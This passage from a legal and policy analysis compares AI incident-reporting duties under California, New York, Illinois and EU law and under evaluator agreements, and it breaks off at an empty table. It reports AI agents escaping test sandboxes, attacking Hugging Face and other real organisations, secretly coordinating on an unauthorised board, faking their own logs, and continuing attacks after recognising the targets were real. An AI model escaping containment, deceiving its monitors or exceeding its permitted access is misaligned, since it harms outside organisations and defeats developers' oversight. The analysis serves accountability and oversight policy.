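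Once the developer has the report, it is responsible for making sure someone acts on it. If the developer stalls, the evaluator and the host should press it, because they have the contacts to do so and the skill to tell whether a fix works. A lone researcher can't reasonably be expected to do the same. The common law differs on the evaluator, which under the reasoning in *Reeser* could tell the developer and do nothing more.

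If each of the four assumes that somebody better placed has already reported the flaw, the developer hears nothing. Unlike Collins's beach-goers, who must look at what the others are doing, they can't see each other. The safest rule is for each to report the flaw without guessing whether the others have, and to ask the developer whether it already knew.

### Silence or a flood of reports

Critics of broad duties say such duties would make people avoid learning about dangers. In *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark dissented partly because he thought patients would stop confiding in therapists who might expose them, which would lead to more violence. Liability for negligent undertaking has a similar drawback. The firm in *Reeser* escaped liability because it had promised so little, and an evaluator's lawyers could easily advise it to do the same. Young noticed that people who feel blamed look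 for excuses or for someone else to blame.

Much of the fear of looking for dangers depends on what the law punishes. If the law penalizes people for failing to report a credible finding, but not for having looked, looking is less risky. This doesn't help with a company that keeps no records and so never has a finding to report. Companies that profit from the model probably need a duty to look as well as a duty to report, though this would mean giving up some of their customers' confidentiality.

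Four independent reports of the same flaw are useful, since if four strangers found it, criminals probably can too. Thousands of reports of trivial jailbreaks would be a problem, so a duty to report should cover only findings that would allow serious harm if true, and that the holder can describe well enough for someone else to check. Someone would still have to sort these reports, and the companies that profit from the model have the weakest grounds for refusing to pay for that work.

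Early findings will often be wrong. In a case about a drugmaker, the California Supreme Court (2026) was wary of second-guessing companies' decisions because early safety assessments are "often provisional and uncertain". That is a better argument against a duty to withdraw a product than against a duty to report a danger, because someone making a report can say how sure they are, while a withdrawal affects every user even when the evidence is weak.

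## Who must report under United States law

United States law requires only developers to report dangers from frontier models, and only after a few rare events. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring these reports. There is no general federal duty to report.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning. Under the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its own frontier models. Four events qualify:

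- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authority, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to draw out such behaviour.

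A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Risk from information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

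Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. A newly discovered dangerous capability, a universal jailbreak and a customer caught planning an attack all fall outside the definition.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Cal OES can review the reports and pass them to other parts of government, but the reporting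 section gives it no power to order a fix.

Other people may report voluntarily. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where any member of the public can confidentially submit a critical safety incident. A cloud host, an evaluator or a researcher could use it, but by law a report must explain why the event qualifies, and a jailbreak that has hurt nobody would not. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. When developers release a model, they must also publish a way to contact them, but the law does not require them to reply.

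These rules would not have covered Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5, even though the finding led to a worldwide shutdown. California's law did not require Amazon to report the finding because Amazon had not trained Fable 5. Even if Amazon's own models make it a frontier developer, its duty covers only those models. Anthropic had trained Fable 5, but the law did not require it to report the finding either, because nobody had died and the model had not deceived Anthropic.

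According to the law firm O'Melveny, large frontier developers risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that size. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face these fines.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same four events and the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts universities in the state that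 do academic research on AI.

The main change is the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours, starting either when it determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging its internal investigation. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" an incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began. Reports in New York go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and every large developer must give that office the names of three people it can contact.

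Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four events and also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it requires reports to go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law requires independent audits from 2028. Its reporting section does not set its own start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes penalties that match New York's. Victims cannot sue under either state's act.

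| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
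| Urgent deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of usual reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Public may report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

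Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* sets out OpenAI's first account. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released.

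Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it. OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI connected it to its own test only on 20 July, and then announced it. By the time OpenAI knew it had something to report, Hugging Face had already told the police and had disclosed the attack publicly four days earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and GovAI adds that OpenAI notified the EU.

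OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research examine part of the evidence. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had at first said they went to Hugging Face to find the answers.

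The investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Mission Local reported that they studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune reported a single week. Either way, the period began after OpenAI first detected irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when.

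### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Most of the definition didn't apply, because nobody had died or been hurt and nothing suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. The statute's only exclusion for evaluations is in the deception clause and applies to tests designed to elicit deception. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which was designed to measure hacking.

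The deception clause is therefore the best argument that OpenAI had to report, because agents that fake their own logs are deceiving the people who monitor them. It is less clear whether this demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents secretly cooperating to attack an outside company might seem to demonstrate one, but Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, and the attack was a long way from killing 50 people. Both readings are defensible, and Cal OES has not publicly explained which part of the definition it relied on.

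Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its report, so he may not have known about the faked logs. When Mission Local asked Cal OES again after the report appeared, a spokesperson replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair, but a company whose own model breaks into someone else's systems is in a different position from a company that has been hacked.

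New York and Illinois use the same definition, so officials who read it as Cal OES did would also have found nothing to report. Even if California had required a report, the 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have been 4 August. Hugging Face needed to hear about OpenAI's agents before they attacked it, and OpenAI's first signs of trouble came in May.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener is defending his own bill, but it would at least have required annual outside audits. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

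OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants a wider definition too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company proposed covering conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that it probably would not cover. In May and August, an Anthropic model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

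### The federal government

A CNA news explainer published in September found no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deception before they cause concrete harm. Some general laws apply to the consequences. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about the safety of their products. A model's escape from a test environment may trigger none of these laws. The four-day rule does not yet apply to Anthropic, which filed to go public in October, but it would once the company was listed.

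Two proposals in Congress would go further. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The other proposal would create a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary ask for evidence that they had done so. The first would do more for early warnings, because it could apply before anyone was hurt. Both were still proposals in mid-September.

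On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). None of these requires companies to tell the government about an incident. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models, did not sign it.

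The government moved closer to a reporting rule in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer cites no law that requires these disclosures, and said in early November that the government was still building its reporting system.

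Developers still have reason to take such a demand seriously. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity as part of the settlement that brought Fable 5 back, and the Commerce Department can reimpose its export controls if the company breaks that promise. This may be the closest thing to an enforceable federal reporting duty on a developer, and it applies only to Anthropic.

The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. Their document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or security measures its operator set up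 to limit it or keep humans in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications would too.

Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot alter unnoticed, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. An event does not count as a control incident if its primary cause is manipulation by an outsider, so the practices do not cover a jailbreak like Amazon's. The task force's wider process is meant to include jailbreaks, but Hoefer describes it as a channel for the companies that build models, and it is unclear whether a cloud host could use it to report a finding about another company's model.

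The practices could gain legal force through state law. California and New York may each designate federal guidance on incident reporting that is at least as strict as their own rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the guidance instead of the state's rules, and it breaks state law if it doesn't. Neither state has to designate any guidance, and guidance that only invites companies to share information would have difficulty meeting the strictness requirement.

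### The argument over near misses

The October practices also define a control near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They offer companies channels for reporting such events to the three agencies. GovAI wants such reports to be compulsory and to include events that arise in training, evaluation and internal use.

OpenAI's experience strongly supports GovAI's position. The company detected irregular activity about two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses might have brought those signs to someone with no stake in continuing the tests. Reporting would not have guaranteed action, but under the present rules nobody outside OpenAI had the chance to act.

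Near misses are also more common than disasters, so they reveal patterns sooner. Hoefer points out that a collection of reports can show which controls keep failing, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. Studying the Hugging Face breach alone could show only how one set of controls failed once.

Under a voluntary system, a company that admits to a near miss invites investigations and bad headlines that a competitor can avoid by keeping quiet. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from other developers did not mean they had none. Meta has since disclosed one. Compulsory reporting would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet if someone checked that companies complied.

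The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad mandates bury serious signals, and the objection has some force here. Agents try many things during testing, so a vague rule could require a developer to report thousands of harmless failures. Legislators could avoid much of this by limiting the duty to attempts by an agent to reach systems outside the developer's control or to hide from the developer's monitoring. The visa applications and the faked logs would both count, but a forbidden command that returned an error message would not.

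Liability is a more serious objection. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a developer trying to avoid the same mistake. In Illinois the developer must send its report to the attorney general, who also enforces the penalties, and in New York the office that receives reports must consider forwarding them to the attorney general. Exempting reports from public records requests keeps them from journalists but not from the official who can sue. A company facing this risk will have its lawyers write the report, and it may leave out the details that other developers most need. GovAI proposes pilot schemes that would protect companies that report early and candidly. The protection would have to be limited so that a company couldn't escape the consequences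 of negligence by reporting it.

A reporting deadline also has no effect until the developer notices the event. In July another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this only in late September, and in early October it told the police, who criticised the delay. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would not have started running until September. Compulsory reporting might even make a company less eager to look for incidents. GovAI therefore also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company that runs it. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which for days did not know whom to call.

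The case for compulsory reporting of a narrow class of near misses seems stronger than the case for voluntary reporting, because a voluntary system depends on companies offering evidence against themselves. But compulsory reporting would require a recipient that can judge the reports. Under SB 53, an emergency services agency can read a report, forward it and count it in an annual summary, but the law does not require the agency to find out whether the developer has fixed the problem.

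## Who must report under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act introduced a duty to report incidents with general-purpose AI before any American state adopted one. In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions with such a mandate, the EU and China. The Act binds companies that put AI on the EU market even if they are established elsewhere (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

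The Act has two reporting systems that barely overlap. One covers the developers of the most capable models. The other covers "high-risk" products, meaning AI used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The Act calls anyone who develops a model or a product and puts it on the market a provider, and uses "deployer" only for an organisation that uses the product. If a software company builds a tool for screening job applications on an OpenAI model and sells it to a bank, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank is the deployer. These terms can mislead because most writers on AI supply chains would also call the software company a deployer.

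### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale down the supply chain. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove the duty, according to Tech Policy Press.

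Providers of these models must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision). The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49). It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists:

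- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is much wider than California's. It could apply if a poisoner killed one person with a model's expert help, whereas California's catastrophic-risk clause requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the EU definition covers only harm that has already happened, so Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 would have been outside it as well.

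The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves a lot to interpretation. DLA Piper notes that the Act barely explains many of its terms and that industry has complained about this. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

More precise rules come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security sets a deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

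- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, or a model's copying of its own weights to the outside;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The first report can be incomplete. The developer must update it at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that has not signed the Code must meet only the vaguer standard of reporting "without undue delay".

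Hennis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training company, that OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. He points out that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and revise their safety plans. They need not report near misses to Brussels, however, so the people who read about them are the developer's own staff. He also notes that, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to argue that an event was too minor to report.

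Developers that sign the Code also agree to tell users, businesses that build on their models and other third parties which channels they can use to report serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. The Code does not require these third parties to report.

### High-risk products

Under Article 26, a deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the national regulators. If it cannot reach the provider, it must make the provider's report itself. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using the system. In the recruitment example, the bank would have to report the problem and stop using the system.

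The software company would then have to report under Article 73 as soon as it established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days. The deadlines for deaths and critical infrastructure match the Code's, but cyberattacks have no separate deadline. The company would also have to investigate, and to avoid altering the system in a way that could hide the cause until it had informed the authorities.

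This arrangement comes closer than anything else in the Act to making a particular party responsible for acting on a warning. Its weakness is that if the fault lay in OpenAI's model, Article 73 would require the software company to report it to the regulator, but not to OpenAI or the other companies building on the same model.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 26. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly.

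Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the postponement did not cover. It has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so probably nobody has to report under Article 73 yet.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would become a provider if it turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants.

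The test for models is different. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few businesses will use that much when they fine-tune a frontier model. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that computing power, so a company could make a model far more dangerous without becoming its provider or taking on any duty to report what the model then does.

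### Routes for everyone else

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes several channels that the AI Office opened in August 2026. Anyone can use the complaints tool, but only under their own name and only about certain AI systems. It excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the public can complain about these. So a member of the public may be able to use the tool to complain about an app that fakes nude photographs, but not about a developer that concealed an escaped agent.

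A separate whistleblower tool does cover general-purpose models. People with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff, can use it to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

Article 89 lets "downstream providers" complain that a model's provider has broken the Act, if they give reasons. Downstream providers are companies that build an AI system on someone else's model. A cloud host that only resells a model does not qualify, but one that also builds its own assistant on the model would. Showing a breach is harder than qualifying. A jailbreak is not in itself a breach, because the Act does not require models to be immune to jailbreaks.

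Article 90 fits early warnings best. It allows the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, to send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel doesn't have to wait for someone to be hurt or break a rule. The AI Office can then use its powers to demand documents and test the model. But the panel doesn't have to send an alert, and the Act gives outsiders no right to submit findings to it, so evaluators who know a panel member are better placed to raise a concern.

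| Route | Third-party evaluator | Cloud host | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident report on a model (Article 55) | Absent | Must, but only for its own models | Absent |
| Serious-incident report on a high-risk system (Articles 26 and 73) | Absent | Absent as a host | Absent |
| Public complaints tool | May, but not about model duties | May, but not about model duties | May, but not about model duties |
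| Whistleblower tool | Staff may, if they work with the developer | Staff probably may | Usually absent |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Absent | May, if it builds its own system on the model | Absent, unless they sell such a system |
| Scientific panel alert (Article 90) | Only through the panel | Only through the panel | Only through the panel |

Apart from the developer, then, nobody who discovers a dangerous capability in a frontier model has to tell the EU.

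### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Three days later the Commission confirmed that it had received the company's notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The notification was therefore within the five days the Code allows for reporting cyberattacks. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI was obliged to report, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied.

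One difficulty is showing that the harm qualifies under the Act, since nobody was injured. "Serious harm to property" fits best, and the Code's five-day deadline shows that its drafters expected some cyberattacks to count. But the Code cannot widen the Act's definition, so someone would still have to show that the harm was serious.

The larger difficulty is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rules apply when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. An escape hardly fits the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data.

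Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The facts make this plausible. OpenAI was testing two models together, and one, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so it is hard to describe the exercise as testing before release. If OpenAI had tested only its unreleased model, the agents could have done the same damage, but the company would have had a much better argument for not reporting it.

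The think tank cep takes the opposite view of this breach in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that Article 2(8) excludes it because the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. That description fits only one of the two models. A Commission official has gone further than Herbosch in the other direction. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report, the official said the Act could apply if a model's escape from its test environment affects the EU market.

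The official's reading has some support in the Act's preamble. Recital 115, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and development mostly happens before release. But recitals help courts interpret the articles and cannot override them, and Article 2(8) depends on whether a model has been released, not on what it damages. The Commission's best argument may be that breaking into another company is no longer "testing" in any ordinary sense. A court might accept that, but developers would have to guess until one did. Herbosch seems right that the present text leaves too much to chance. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards to test it before release, so the exclusion is widest when an escape could be most dangerous. Legislators could settle the matter by stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches systems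 outside the developer's control.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than California's $1 million. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 people when it received them, according to The Next Web.

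In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had apparently looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal incident report on this (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

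Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents turned a German-language wiki into their own message board. Hennis writes that OpenAI filed a serious incident report, even though the event hardly fits the definition. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed none. Euractiv is the more reliable source because it was questioning the Commission directly, while Hennis is commenting from outside. If Euractiv is right, the episode is evidence of the narrow reading rather than of a company reporting more than it must.

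In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. By then Anthropic had disclosed that a review of more than 140,000 of its own test runs had found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

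On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had been filing reports but that these did not give the Commission a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that Virkkunen thought companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

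Virkkunen said that requests for information are usually the first step and that formal investigations may follow. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

National regulators, who will receive the reports on high-risk products, are further behind. A Politico investigation, reported in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), found that sixteen member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. Six had still chosen nobody, and ten had made only provisional decisions.

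GovAI notes that, even after a report reaches the Commission, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. After OpenAI notified the Commission in July, the Act did not require anyone to tell the other developers how OpenAI's agents had got out.

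## Findings made by third-party evaluators

None of these reporting laws covers outside evaluators, so what they say about a danger and to whom depends mainly on their agreements with developers. In the summer of 2026, the dangers included the evaluators' own test environments, from which several developers' models had attacked real organisations.

### How evaluators get access, and what they promise in return

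An evaluator needs the developer's help to test a model before release or with its safeguards off. Without that help, an evaluator could test it as a customer once it is on sale, but the safeguards would hide much of what the model can do, and any warning would come after release.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Evaluators often get only black-box access, little information about how the developer built the model, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,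 and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irregular, a commercial testing firm, gives its usual turnaround as 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An evaluator working that quickly can miss a dangerous ability, or lack the evidence to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

In exchange, evaluators accept limits on what they can disclose. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for the test among the legal safeguards available to developers. Some of the risks these safeguards address are serious, such as an evaluator leaking a way past a model's defences. But Charnock and colleagues also discuss the risk to a developer's reputation if alarming behaviour became public, and a confidentiality clause written to prevent that could suppress a warning.

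Terms vary considerably among the best-known evaluators. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen sensitive information. It said this was not true of its other published reports. That same year, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model deceived people so often. Anthropic published this advice in the technical document released with the finished model.

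Government evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. Country News reports that AISI receives models under voluntary agreements, and AISI describes itself as a secondary check rather than a regulator. CAISI, the US testing centre, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. Its parent agency, NIST, said then that CAISI would get major models before and after release and give the companies feedback on safety.

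None of these evaluators can count on access to a developer's next model. Even without a threat, an evaluator may fear losing access if it embarrasses the developer. This pressure is probably strongest on firms that also need the developer's fees.

### The faulty test environment at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well unreleased models can break into them. It usually sets a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find secret information hidden on another machine. From at least April 2026, models were reaching the real internet from Irregular's environment and attacking organisations unconnected to the tests.

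Anthropic, a customer of Irregular, found the fault by reviewing its own past tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. On the first day, Anthropic found suspicious records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents across six runs. In each incident, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames this on a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

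The most serious incident involved a fictional company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry, expecting an imaginary company's machines to install it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In a separate scenario, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's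 application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had noticed nothing until then, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. Anthropic also gave PyPI's staff technical details of the attack, but its account does not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that had run the package.

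Irregular then passed the warning to its other customers. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name, and had used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July. Some of those developers went public much sooner than others.

| Developer | How it learned | Public disclosure | Who told the victims |
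|---|---|---|---|
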